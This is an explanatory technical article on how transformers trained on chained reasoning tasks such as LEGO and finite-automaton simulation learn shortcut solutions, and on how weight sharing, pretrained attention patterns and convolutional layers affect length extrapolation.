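# Shortcut solutions in transformers trained on chains of reasoning, and how architecture and data can prevent them

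## Chains of reasoning, shortcuts and how transformers compute

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. Researchers who train transformers on problems with several steps, where each step needs the result of the one before, often find that the network gives right answers without carrying out those steps. They call the method it uses instead a shortcut. Some shortcuts fail when the problems change slightly, while others are faster ways of doing the same computation and always give the right answer. Which kind a network learns depends on its architecture, the training problems and whether the training data include the intermediate results.

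A solver is given four assignments in scrambled order and must find d: a = +1; d = −c; b = −a; c = b. It can start from the only known variable and work forward: a is +1, so b is −1, so c is −1, so d is +1. This is the intended chain, the sequence of dependent steps that the task's designers expect a solver to carry out. A quicker way is to count the minus signs, without working out b or c. The variable d is the only one that occurs just once, which marks it as the end of the chain, and the four assignments contain two minus signs. An even number of sign flips leaves +1 unchanged, so d is +1.

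In *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022) worked through this example after finding that transformers trained from scratch on such chains got the last variable right earlier than almost all the others. They suspected that the models were counting minus signs. This method can give the wrong answer when an assignment is repeated. In a = +1; b = −a; b = −a, there are two minus signs, which points to +1, but following the steps gives −1. The count can also fail when a problem contains two separate chains, because it combines their signs.

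### How a transformer computes

A transformer receives its input as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or, in a task like this one, single symbols such as b or the minus sign. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information between positions, and a small feed-forward network then processes the vector at each position separately. Both add their result to the incoming vector instead of replacing it, so later layers can still use earlier information.

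Attention works as follows, in the standard form that Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) give in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. From the vector at each position the layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v. The score between positions i and j is the dot product of q(i) and k(j), divided by the square root of the key's length. The softmax function turns the scores s(i, 1), …, s(i, n) into positive weights that sum to one:

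weight(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / (exp(s(i, 1)) + … + exp(s(i, n)))

Position i then receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. If one score is far above the rest, the result is close to a copy of the value at a single position, so the b in "c = b" can retrieve whatever the network has computed at "b = −a". If all scores are equal, the result is an average over the whole sequence, which is nearly enough to count the minus signs. The same mechanism can therefore support the intended chain and the shortcut equally well. A layer usually runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel.

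Models that generate text add a causal mask, which lets each position take in information only from itself and earlier positions. The order of the input then matters. In the example above, a masked network cannot work out d at "d = −c", because "b = −a" and "c = b" come after it, so it has to work out d at a later position. BERT, an older language model and one of the two architectures that Zhang and colleagues trained, has no such mask.

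All positions in a layer compute at the same time, and each uses only the output of the layer below. A network with twelve layers therefore has twelve rounds of communication between positions, however long the input is. Depth thus bounds the number of serial computations in a transformer that answers directly, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) state in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*.

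Complexity theorists have made the limit precise by comparing transformers with circuits of logic gates. If the number of layers is fixed and numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length, a transformer that answers directly can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. Theorists believe many step-by-step problems lie outside TC⁰, but this is a conjecture. When Kolaitis and Sengupta published their survey in August 2026, it was still unknown whether TC⁰ contains every problem solvable in polynomial time.

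A network can follow a chain of twelve steps with fewer than twelve layers, because it can combine steps. In one round it can combine "d = −c" and "c = b" into "d = −b" while, at another position, it combines "b = −a" and "a = +1" into "b = −1". A second round joins the two results and gives d = +1. In *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculated the longest chain that L attention layers can follow in one pass. They assumed a simple set of rules for passing information between positions, and vectors large enough to hold all the information. The maximum lies between 2^(L−1) − 1 and (3^(L−1) − 1)/2 steps, depending on the order in which the links appear in the input. That makes three or four steps for three layers, and between seven and thirteen for four. A three-layer network that they trained reached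 the predicted maximum.

Growth of this kind makes the depth limit much less restrictive for inputs of ordinary size. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, studied looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly (weight sharing). They calculated that 32 layers are enough to decide whether two points are connected in a graph of up to 128 points, and 80 layers are enough for up to 2.1 billion points.

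Results like these show what a transformer could compute with the right parameters, but training may not find those parameters. In some tasks, the steps also can't be merged as freely. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models from scratch on questions that take two, three or four steps. The number of layers required grew linearly with the number of steps, and the amount of training data required grew exponentially. They also offer a theoretical explanation of why the extra depth is necessary in their setting.

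### Implicit reasoning and written steps

So far, the model has gone from input to answer in a single pass and output only the answer. This is implicit reasoning, which *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) defines as reasoning whose intermediate steps remain internal. A model can instead write its steps down. For the four assignments, it would output a = +1, b = −1 and c = −1 before d. The literature calls such written steps a scratchpad or a chain of thought.

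Writing out steps helps because every token the model outputs becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the full stack of layers can work again on a result from the top of the network. Li and colleagues showed that T written steps raise the number of possible serial computations from the depth of the network to T, and that a transformer of fixed depth can then solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. But according to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), the steps add little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input length, while a number proportional to the length adds real power on sequential problems.

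Researchers have not settled whether the steps a transformer writes are the ones that produce its answer, according to *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning.

Large models can now do a good deal without writing out intermediate steps. According to a rough estimate in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeds half the time, without written steps, on tasks that take people around 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same evaluators had expected models to pass seven minutes by 2028. This measure shows how hard the tasks are for people, but not how many dependent steps the network carries out to reach an answer.

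### Two senses of "shortcut"

A shortcut, in the statistical sense, is a rule that is right on the training distribution but wrong on other valid problems of the same task. Counting minus signs is an example. It works on Zhang and colleagues' training problems because each is one unbroken chain with every assignment written once, and it fails when either condition doesn't hold.

In the computational sense, a shortcut is a method that needs far fewer sequential steps than the intended chain. For example, a network can merge assignments in pairs. Each round can double the length of the stretch it has covered, so a chain of 64 assignments takes about six rounds. This method is exactly correct on all chains, including those with repeated assignments. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) uses the word in this sense, defined by the depth of the network. It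 calls such solutions "perfectly valid", and someone who wants only right answers has no reason to prevent them.

A method can be a shortcut in both senses. The sign count, for example, replaces a chain of steps with a single tally and also fails on valid problems. Perhaps for this reason, papers often mix the two senses. Pan and colleagues describe shortcuts as statistical correlations or surface-level heuristics that imitate reasoning, which excludes exact shortcuts. Liu and colleagues, whose own constructions are exact, describe the shortcuts in the LEGO paper as similar to theirs.

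A computational shortcut that a network has only partly learned can behave like a statistical one. Suppose the task is to say whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The intended chain of reasoning keeps a single bit and flips it each time it reads a one. A transformer can do the task in one layer, where attention adds up the ones and the feed-forward network converts the sum to odd or even. This method is correct in principle, but the feed-forward network has to learn the right output for each possible sum, and it can learn that only for sums that occur in training. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy fell on strings whose number of ones had been rare in training, which fits this account, though they present it as only one possible explanation.

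Statistical and computational shortcuts take different evidence to detect. A single well-chosen problem can expose a statistical shortcut, because the rule gives a wrong answer there. A computational shortcut that is exact always gives the right answer, so distinguishing it from the intended chain requires examining the inside of the network or showing that the network has too few layers to have taken the steps one at a time.

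### Why researchers use synthetic tasks

Nobody can say for certain which chain of reasoning is intended for an arbitrary question, or what was in a language model's training data. Suppose a model is asked in which country a novel's author was born. The intended chain goes from the novel to its author and then to the country. If the novel and the country often occur together in the training text, the model can answer without using the author. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) warns that such co-occurrence may inflate apparent progress on factual reasoning. Pan and colleagues report a study in which performance dropped by nearly a factor of three after researchers removed direct associations of this kind.

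With a synthetic task, researchers write the program that generates the problems, so they know a correct procedure and every intermediate value. They can also generate as much data as they like. Chains of ten or more assignments allow well over a billion different problems, while the training set that Zhang and colleagues used for chains of twelve had only 120,000, so a network that does well on new problems cannot have memorised the answers. Researchers can also build problems on which two procedures give different answers, such as the doubled assignment b = −a. They can easily generate thousands of these, whereas in natural text someone would have to find them.

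Experiments that train a small network from scratch on one task show what its architecture can learn from those data, but not how often a large model trained on many kinds of text relies on a similar shortcut. The LEGO experiments give a reason for caution about applying such results to large models, because versions of the same networks that had first been trained on ordinary text showed no evidence of using the sign count.

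Failures in small models are even harder to generalize to large ones. A small model may fail because it has too little data or too few parameters, or because its training set-up is unlike any used for large models. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes earlier evidence as mixed and inconclusive on whether language models can combine two facts without writing out the steps. It introduces a controlled test in which success is definitive evidence that they can, but it does not claim that failure is definitive evidence that they can't.

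### How researchers look for shortcuts

Researchers usually start by measuring in-distribution accuracy, the share of right answers on new problems drawn in the same way as the training problems. A model that relies on a statistical shortcut can score perfectly on this measure. An out-of-distribution test uses valid problems drawn differently, such as strings with far more ones than the training strings. The most common test of this type is length extrapolation, in which researchers train a model on short chains and test it on longer ones. Zhang and colleagues, for example, gave their networks the correct values of only the first six variables during training and then tested them on all twelve.

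Other methods examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a particular value from those activations. If a probe can read c from the middle layers while the network is solving for d, those layers contain information about c, but the network may not use it.

An attention map plots the attention weights in one head, with a row for each position receiving information and a column for each position supplying it. The map can show, for instance, that a head links every b in the input to every other b.

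Activation patching is an intervention in which researchers run the network on two problems, say one with a = +1 and one with a = −1, copy an activation from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes. If replacing the activation that seems to hold c flips the answer for d, the network was using that activation.

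## Following a chain of signed assignments: the LEGO task

The scrambled assignments a = +1; d = −c; b = −a; c = b are a small problem from the LEGO (Learning Equality and Group Operations) task. Zhang and colleagues designed the task so that a network needs only to recognise that two occurrences of a letter stand for the same variable and to apply an operation to a value.

In general, each clause has the form a = gx, where g is an operation from a group (a set of operations that can be combined and undone) and x is either a known value or another variable. The main experiments use a group of two operations, keeping the sign (+) and flipping it (−), and two values, +1 and −1.

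To generate a problem with a chain of 12 variables, a program draws 12 different letters, gives each one the value +1 or −1 with equal probability, and works out the sign that connects each variable to the one before. Then it shuffles the clauses. Variables are numbered by their place in the chain, not in the text, so #0 is the variable whose value the problem states and #11 is the last.

The main experiments use two networks, BERT and ALBERT, each with 12 layers. They read all the clauses at once and write no intermediate steps. A linear classifier outputs +1 or −1 at the first token of each clause, which is the letter that the clause defines. One pass therefore produces 12 answers, one per clause, and guessing gets about half of them right.

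The researchers choose which of the 12 answers count in training, often only #0 to #5. The input always contains the whole chain, and the shuffling spreads the first six variables over every position in the text. A network tested on longer inputs than it was trained on can fail simply because the later positions are new to it. LEGO has no new positions at test time, so length extrapolation means correctly answering variables further along the chain than any that counted in training.

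### The sign count and where it fails

In the four-clause problem, the sign count gives d = +1 without needing the values of b or c. Once a network has d, it can work backwards, using d = −c to get c = −1 and then c = b to get b = −1. Zhang and colleagues think the networks that fail to extrapolate do something similar, jumping to the end of the chain and filling in the rest from both ends. In a chain of 12, working from both ends roughly halves the longest run of dependent steps, so the shortcut is computational as well as statistical.

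The count fails when the clauses form two chains, as in a = +1; b = +1; c = −a; d = −b. Both c and d occur once. Because there are two minus signs, the count gives +1 for each, but following the clauses gives −1. A chain that branches, such as a = +1; b = −a; c = −a, leads to the same mistake. In a = +1; b = a; c = −a; c = −b, the last clause only repeats what the others imply, but it leaves no letter that occurs exactly once, and its extra minus sign makes the count give +1 for c instead of −1.

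None of these forms occurs in the training data, and Zhang and colleagues worked out the failures from the rule itself. Their experiments instead looked for the count in the order in which networks learn the variables and in the effect of feedback on the last variable.

### Evidence for the sign count

Both BERT and ALBERT had this early success on the last variable, #11, when they started from random parameters and had feedback on all 12 variables. A network learning to follow the chain would get #11 last. As #11 improved, each network got worse at a variable it had already learned, #2 in ALBERT and #3 in BERT. Later the accuracy on #11 fell too, and then rose again with the rest. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the networks abandoning the count for a method that gives all 12 values. By the end of training, both networks had high in-distribution accuracy on the whole chain, so their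 final accuracy alone would not have revealed these earlier changes.

A second experiment tested whether the count does any lasting harm. One set of networks had feedback only on #0 to #4, so training did not reward a rule for the end of the chain. Another set also had feedback on #11. The second set did worse on the variables just beyond the training range, #5 for BERT and #6 for ALBERT, even though it had strictly more information.

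This comparison is stronger evidence than the learning curves because the two sets of networks differ only in the feedback on #11. It shows that an incentive to find the last value early makes extrapolation worse. Counting minus signs is the obvious way to find that value on this task, but the networks could be using some other rule for the end of the chain that has the same effect.

### Weight sharing and random depth

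Following a chain means repeatedly taking a variable whose value is known, finding the clause that uses it, and applying the sign. A looped network seems well suited to this because, once its shared layer can extend the chain by one variable, each further pass should extend it by one more.

ALBERT is such a network. Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *ALBERT* to save memory in language pretraining. It has about 12 million parameters, compared with 108 million for the BERT model with the same number of layers.

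With feedback on variables #0 to #5, BERT did somewhat better than chance on #6 and no better than chance on later ones. ALBERT was almost perfect on #6 and #7 and better than chance on #8, so weight sharing extended generalization by about two variables. ALBERT mastered #6 as soon as it had mastered the six training variables, while BERT's accuracy on #6 kept rising slowly after it had fitted the training variables perfectly. Zhang and colleagues take ALBERT's sudden gain as a sign that it had learned a step it could reuse.

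ALBERT has only a ninth as many parameters as BERT, so it may do better simply because it has less room to memorise. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training a "thin" BERT, with fewer hidden units and about as many parameters as ALBERT. It did no better than chance, even on the chain lengths in its training data, as Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026) note in *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*.

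Having few parameters is therefore not enough. The control is imperfect because the thin BERT is narrower than ALBERT, which may have contributed to the collapse. Redman and colleagues also trained BERT models with fewer layers or fewer attention heads on a related task, and none extrapolated as well as the full-size ALBERT.

Results for other looped networks are mixed. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026), a looped network solved 90.6% of problems longer than those it was trained on, while a seven-layer network without weight sharing solved 28.1%. But *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) describes tasks on which looped networks did not extrapolate.

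Weight sharing did not stop the sign count. ALBERT learned #11 early, just as BERT did, and feedback on #11 hurt its extrapolation too.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to make ALBERT follow the intended chain more closely by varying its depth during training. They reasoned that if each pass adds one variable, passes after the end of the chain should change nothing, and the answers should be readable from any sufficiently late layer. For each training batch, they drew a whole number between 6 and 12 and applied the shared layer that many times. At test time, they always applied it 12 times. Because the number of remaining passes varies during training, the network has to keep the right values in place once it has found them.

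Random depth clearly improved extrapolation. It also encourages stability, which weight sharing alone does not guarantee. Lan and colleagues compared the vectors entering and leaving each layer of a larger ALBERT trained on text, and found that they oscillated through all 24 layers instead of settling. Zhang and colleagues report only the gain in extrapolation from random depth, so it is still unknown whether random depth also keeps a network from learning the sign count.

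### Pretraining and ready-made attention heads

Pretraining on ordinary text improved extrapolation and removed evidence of the counting shortcut. A BERT model initialized with its published pretrained parameters got much further along the chain than one initialized randomly, and needed far fewer passes over the data. When pretrained BERT and ALBERT received feedback on all 12 variables, accuracy on #11 rose at the same time as accuracy on the others or later.

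Zhang and colleagues looked for a simpler explanation than the networks having learned to reason from text. They first replaced "=" and "−" with arbitrary tokens to check whether pretrained BERT benefited from already knowing what these symbols mean. Performance stayed the same.

The attention maps suggested a better explanation. Before any training on LEGO, some heads in the first two layers of pretrained BERT already linked each token to other occurrences of the same token. Zhang and colleagues call this pattern association. A network needs it to carry a value from "b = −a" to "c = b", however far apart the clauses are. Other heads linked each token to its immediate neighbours, a pattern they call manipulation. This helps the network apply the sign in a clause and carry the value from the right-hand side to the left. Both patterns are useful for reading text, so language pretraining produces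 them without logic problems.

To test the explanation, the researchers built the two patterns into networks that had not been trained on text. They picked two heads at random in every layer and trained them to match two target attention maps, but did not constrain the other heads.

The target for manipulation, M, puts most of the weight near the token's own position. For example, with the filter 1, 2, 4, 2, 1, a token that isn't near either end of the input gives 40% of its weight to itself, 20% to each neighbour and 10% to each token two places away. The target for association, A, divides the weight equally among the other occurrences of the same token and gives none to the token itself.

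The training then minimises what Zhang and colleagues call the mimicking loss:

L = E over x of [ Σ over layers l of (1/T) Σ over positions t of ( KL(P(l, t) ‖ M(t)) + KL(Q(l, t) ‖ A(t)) ) ]

Here x is a sequence of T random tokens. P(l, t) and Q(l, t) are the attention weights that the two chosen heads in layer l use at position t, and M(t) and A(t) are the target weights. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of weights is from another and is zero when they match. Because the sequences are random, they contain no chains, and the network can't learn anything from them about the value of a variable. Training until the loss is close to zero takes negligible time compared with language pretraining.

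After this preparation, BERT extrapolated much better than it did from random parameters, but it gained only part of the benefit of pretraining. With feedback on all 12 variables, accuracy on #11 no longer rose early in either BERT or ALBERT. This is good evidence that the networks don't need knowledge from text to avoid the counting shortcut.

Zhang and colleagues speculate that the difference comes from how fast each network learns. By the time a randomly initialised BERT has learned the count, a pretrained one already gets every variable right. On this account, a network can learn either method and learns whichever is easier from its starting point. Counting minus signs needs little more than an average over the input. Following a clause needs a head that finds the matching letter. A randomly initialised network has to discover such a head before it benefits from it, while a network that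 starts with one avoids that delay.

Later work supports the general idea that useful structure from pretraining often sits in the attention layers, although it does not test the LEGO shortcut. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that when small transformers were first trained on data from simple algorithms, the benefits for later tasks were often greatest in the attention layers, and that these layers could give another network a better starting point. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), copying only the attention layers beat copying the whole model by 80 percentage points for one pair of tasks. For reversed addition, however, the feed-forward layers did better than the attention layers.

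In *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, Trockman and Kolter (2023) imitated pretrained attention without any training. They set the product of the query and key weights close to the identity matrix, and the product of the value and output weights close to its negative. The first setting makes the attention score between two positions roughly the dot product of their vectors, so tokens attend to similar tokens, much as in an association head. The method raised accuracy by more than 5% on CIFAR-10 and more than 4% on ImageNet, two standard labelled image datasets.

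Zhang and colleagues also built the local pattern into the architecture. Their modified network uses a filter called a convolution to mix the vectors of nearby tokens, then computes each query, key and value from the result. The filter treats each entry of the vectors separately, so it adds few parameters. With this change, randomly initialised BERT and ALBERT showed no early rise on #11 and extrapolated almost as well as the pretrained models.

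The same modification also helped with a more practical problem, predicting the output of short C programs. The network reads a program and five starting numbers, then predicts the five final numbers, each between −4 and 4. The convolutional BERT did significantly better than the ordinary one, with less than 0.5% more parameters. A later version of the LEGO paper proposes another module, LEGO attention, which Zhang and colleagues tested on language pretraining, not as a fix for the sign-counting shortcut.

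### Did the networks follow the chain one step at a time?

A network that avoids the sign count may still not follow the intended steps. To see how ALBERT and BERT reach their answers, Zhang and colleagues trained a probe for each layer to predict a variable's value from the vector at that variable's token, keeping the network's parameters fixed. If a network resolves one variable per layer, the probes should be able to predict #1 at an early layer, #2 a layer later and so on, giving a straight line on a plot of variables against layers.

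Neither network produced a straight line, but ALBERT came closer than BERT, which fits the idea that ALBERT repeats a single step. If ALBERT had learned that step exactly, though, it should have reached all 12 variables after training on six, and it reached only about two beyond those six.

The number of extra variables is also not very precise. Zhang and colleagues repeated the main experiment three times, with new data and new random parameters each time, and the accuracies varied considerably, which they attribute to the small training set. In every run, ALBERT extrapolated better than BERT when both started from random parameters, and pretrained BERT did better than randomly initialised BERT. The comparison between networks is therefore more trustworthy than the accuracy on any single variable.

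The researchers also trained 12-layer networks on chains of 8, 12, 16 and 20 variables, each time withholding feedback on the last six. With chains of 8, feedback covered only the first two variables, and no network extrapolated, not even pretrained BERT. Extrapolation improved as the chains got longer, most steadily for pretrained BERT. It was strong at 20 variables, which is strange because a 12-layer network that resolved one variable per layer could not reach the last six.

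The networks must therefore have combined steps. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long chains leads the networks to a more compact representation that still works on variables beyond the training range. Experiments with shallower networks are consistent with this. On chains of 12, deeper networks extrapolated better. Networks seemed to need a minimum depth to learn even the training variables, but this minimum grew more slowly than the length of the chain. Merging neighbouring clauses, as in the calculations by Tian and colleagues, is a computational shortcut that would produce this pattern.

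In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) studied a similar task and changed the network's internal values to see how this affected the answer, which none of the experiments above did. Their programs have 16 lines of assignments, such as q = b or b = 8, followed by a line naming the variable whose value the network must give. The answer is one to four assignments away, and the other lines contain chains irrelevant to the question. A 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters learned the task from 450,000 programs.

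The model went through three phases. At first it guessed digits and was right about 12% of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56%, mainly because it had learned to output the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This statistical shortcut works because the program that generates the data tends to put the start of a long chain near the top. Much later, accuracy rose to over 99.9%, regardless of where the answer was or how long the chain was.

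Wu and colleagues then used activation patching on the fully trained network, pairing each program with a copy in which the relevant chain started with a different number. In most programs, the value moved along the right-hand sides of the chain's assignments. Different attention heads handled different steps, though one head took part in both the second and third steps.

However, when the answer was on the first line of a program with two or more steps, the network's first layers often sent the number straight to the output position. The network had kept its early rule and added the general method to it. Learning curves could not have revealed this, because accuracy was nearly perfect either way. BERT and ALBERT may likewise have kept some of the sign count after their curves recovered, but the evidence from LEGO does not show whether they did.

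All the LEGO networks described so far answer in a single pass. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that even a one-layer network can learn the task if it writes out each value.

### Learning related tasks one after another

A network that has learned a general step on one task should be able to reuse it on the next. Redman and colleagues tested this with continual LEGO, in which a network trains on several related tasks in turn. They started from a harder form of LEGO, also tried by Zhang and colleagues, that uses the six symmetries of a triangle: doing nothing, two rotations and three reflections. The order of these operations matters, since rotating a triangle and then reflecting it gives a different result from reflecting it first. A network therefore can no longer find the last value by counting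 operations.

Redman and colleagues built three smaller tasks from this group, each with two values and two operations. One operation leaves the value unchanged and the other swaps it. In the first task, for instance, the values are named "spin" and "mirror", and "reflect" turns each into the other. The three tasks have the same structure but use different names. Counting the swaps works again within each task, because the starting value and the number of swaps determine the last variable.

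The networks received feedback on chains of four variables and were tested on chains of up to six. Starting from random parameters, they trained on three tasks in sequence, with 100 passes over the data for each. In the first task, full-size BERT and ALBERT both reached 100% accuracy on four variables. BERT performed at chance on the fifth and sixth variables, while ALBERT extrapolated to them. ALBERT's accuracy on these two variables also improved with each new task. BERT benefited less from its earlier training, and one of its four runs failed to learn the later tasks at all. When either network moved to a new task, its accuracy on the previous one fell to nearly zero.

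When the researchers varied the size of the networks, BERT could learn chains of the training length with only two layers if it had enough attention heads. A chain of four variables has three steps after the starting value, so a two-layer network can't be taking them one at a time. ALBERT needed at least four layers for the same chains, and at least six to be nearly perfect on the fifth variable. This increase in depth with chain length is what we would expect from step-by-step computation, although two data points are weak evidence.

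Redman and colleagues examined small versions of the networks with six layers and one attention head in each. A single head per layer makes the attention maps much easier to read. In ALBERT, the tokens of each clause attended mostly to the clause before it in the chain. This pattern was strongest in the later layers and grew stronger after the second task, as one would expect if the network kept using the same loop. In BERT's later layers, tokens throughout the input attended to one token in the first clause, which Redman and colleagues interpret as a sign of a statistical shortcut.

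BERT's attention pattern doesn't show which rule the model uses. Counting swaps would require the starting value, which is in the first clause. It would also require information from every other clause, and a late layer's attention map can't show whether earlier layers had already collected it. ALBERT's pattern is easier to interpret, but it is also only a correlation. Redman and colleagues say that more work is needed to show causally that the attention patterns carry out a loop. Activation patching like that of Wu and colleagues would be a natural way to do this.

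Forgetting was easy to prevent with replay, which mixes examples from earlier tasks into the training data for the current one. With 1% of the earlier examples, both small networks retained nearly everything and still learned new tasks quickly.

Replay did much less for problems that cut across tasks. Redman and colleagues gave the three tasks one value in common so that a chain could pass from one task into another, then tested the networks on the fifth variable in chains that mixed all three. The small ALBERT scored about 35% without replay, a little above chance, and almost 60% with it. When trained on mixed chains from the start, it scored 85%. The small BERT showed a similar gap. Both networks could therefore retain the individual tasks without being able to combine them reliably, and ALBERT's apparent loop had not given it a fully general method.

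In a different training order, each new stage combined the earlier tasks with the current one within the same chains, so the last stage was the full mixed task. ALBERT then did about as well as when it had trained on mixed chains from the start, but BERT did not. Redman and colleagues conclude that BERT had learned a harmful shortcut during the first task and that later data could not remove it. A general loss of the ability to learn after long training could also explain the result. Telling the two explanations apart would require tracing the shortcut inside the network before and after the mixed chains appear.

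## Simulating finite automata with few layers

A network that solves LEGO has to find each clause before it can apply it. In many other problems, the steps arrive in the right order and the network only has to keep track of the current state. Examples are following a list of left and right moves along a corridor and checking that every bracket in a formula closes. Finite automata are the standard model of such problems. Liu and colleagues used them to work out how few layers a transformer needs for a long chain of steps, then trained networks to see whether they learn solutions with few layers.

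A semiautomaton consists of a finite set of states Q, a finite set of input symbols Σ and a transition function δ, which gives the next state for each pairing of a state with a symbol:

q(t) = δ(q(t−1), σ(t))

An automaton is the same thing plus a rule that turns states into outputs. The parity automaton has two states, even and odd. Reading a 1 switches the state, and reading a 0 leaves it unchanged. A LEGO chain with its clauses in order would be the same machine, with minus signs in place of ones.

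In the simulation task, the network reads T symbols and must output the automaton's state after each one, from a fixed starting state. The intended chain applies the transition function δ once per symbol, and a transformer with T layers could do this literally, with one transition per layer. Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a family of networks, one for each length T, that give the right states on every possible input and whose depth divided by T tends to zero as T grows.

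By itself, this definition also allows uninteresting solutions. A shallow network could store the answers to all |Σ|^T inputs, which for parity at T = 100 means about 10^30 entries. A network with √T layers could instead look up the combined effect of √T symbols in each layer. At T = 100, each layer's table would need only 1,024 entries, one for each combination of ten binary symbols, but at T = 10,000 it would need about 10^30. Liu and colleagues therefore look for shortcuts whose width grows at most polynomially with T and the numbers of states and symbols.

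### Merging moves in pairs

Someone following the intended chain keeps track of one state. A shallow network can instead keep track of what a stretch of input does to every state. Take a corridor of four squares, numbered 0 to 3, with the moves R (right) and L (left), where a move into a wall has no effect. R sends squares 0, 1, 2, 3 to 1, 2, 3, 3, and L sends them to 0, 0, 1, 2. A network can merge two such lists into one without knowing where the walker is. Three rounds are enough for the eight moves R R L L R L R L:

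| Round | Stretch of moves | Where squares 0, 1, 2, 3 end up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R R | 2, 3, 3, 3 |
| 1 | L L | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 | R L (occurs twice) | 0, 1, 2, 2 |
| 2 | R R L L | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | R L R L | 0, 1, 2, 2 |
| 3 | all eight moves | 0, 1, 1, 1 |

A walker who starts on square 3 therefore ends on square 1, and making the moves one at a time gives the same result.

The task is to give the state after each move, so every position needs a list that covers all the moves up to that point. All positions can build their lists at the same time. In round one, position t merges its own move with the move just before it. In round two, it merges the result with the list from two positions back, in round three with the list from four positions back, and so on. After r rounds, each list covers 2^r moves, or all the moves so far if there are fewer, so a hundred moves take seven rounds.

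Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can do this for any semiautomaton, with a depth of order log T. An attention head puts nearly all its weight on one earlier position, and the feed-forward network merges the two lists. The vectors need a length proportional to the number of states, and the feed-forward network needs a width proportional to its square, so machines with few states need only narrow networks. The middle layers contain transitions rather than states. A probe of these layers would not find the walker's square advancing one move per layer, as it would in the intended chain, even though every answer is right.

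### When the number of layers need not grow

Parity needs even fewer layers, since one is enough for a string of any length. Liu and colleagues showed that solvable automata, a large class that extends beyond very simple machines, also need only a fixed number of layers.

The proof uses a theorem that Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes published in 1965, which breaks automata into simpler components, roughly as factorisation breaks whole numbers into primes. A solvable automaton splits into modular counters and memory units. A modular counter adds up its inputs and keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, which is two for parity. A memory unit keeps a value until a new symbol overwrites it. A transformer can simulate either component in one layer. For the counter, attention weights all inputs so far equally, and the feed-forward network turns the total into a remainder. For the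 memory unit, attention selects the most recent symbol that set the value.

The components form a cascade, in which each receives only the input and the states of the components before it. Suppose a dial has four positions and two inputs, "advance", which moves the hand one place, and "reverse", which changes the direction of later moves. The order of the inputs matters. Advance, reverse, advance returns the hand to where it began, while advance, advance, reverse leaves it two places on. A network can still find the hand's position without stepping through the inputs one at a time. One layer counts the reversals up to each point in the sequence, and whether that count is odd or even gives the current direction. The next layer adds up the advances, each as +1 or −1 according to its direction, and takes the remainder after division by four.

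The general guarantee is much weaker than this example suggests. For an automaton with |Q| states, the depth bound is of order |Q|² log |Q|, and the width bounds grow exponentially or faster with |Q|. Ignoring constants, ten states give a few hundred layers, whereas merging in pairs takes about 20 rounds for a million symbols. The theorem is about what happens as T grows without limit. It also gives no procedure for finding the components of a new automaton.

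Far better constructions exist for particular machines. Liu and colleagues found one with two layers for corridors of any length and any number of moves. A running total, with +1 for each R and −1 for each L, gives the right square only if the walker never bumps into a wall. But the totals also show when the walker has reached a wall. In the corridor of four squares, when the total first reaches three above an earlier low, the walker must be at the right-hand wall, whichever square they were on before. No move is blocked after the latest contact with a wall, so the walker's position is the square at that wall plus the net moves since then. The first layer computes the totals, and the second finds the latest contact. The two-layer version needs an operation that takes the maximum of several values, which standard transformers lack. Without it, the feed-forward network has to be deeper or much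 wider.

Automata that rearrange five objects are harder to simulate. Suppose the state is the order of five cups and each symbol rearranges them. The group of all 120 rearrangements is not solvable, so no cascade of counters can reproduce it. David Barrington showed in 1986 that tracking such rearrangements is as hard as any problem in the class NC¹, which contains the problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve when each gate takes only a few inputs. Under the usual limits on size and precision, a transformer of fixed depth can only solve problems in TC⁰. If it could simulate a non-solvable automaton at every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class, and most theorists think they aren't. Merging the rearrangements in pairs still works, so logarithmic depth is enough to track the cups, though fixed depth probably isn't.

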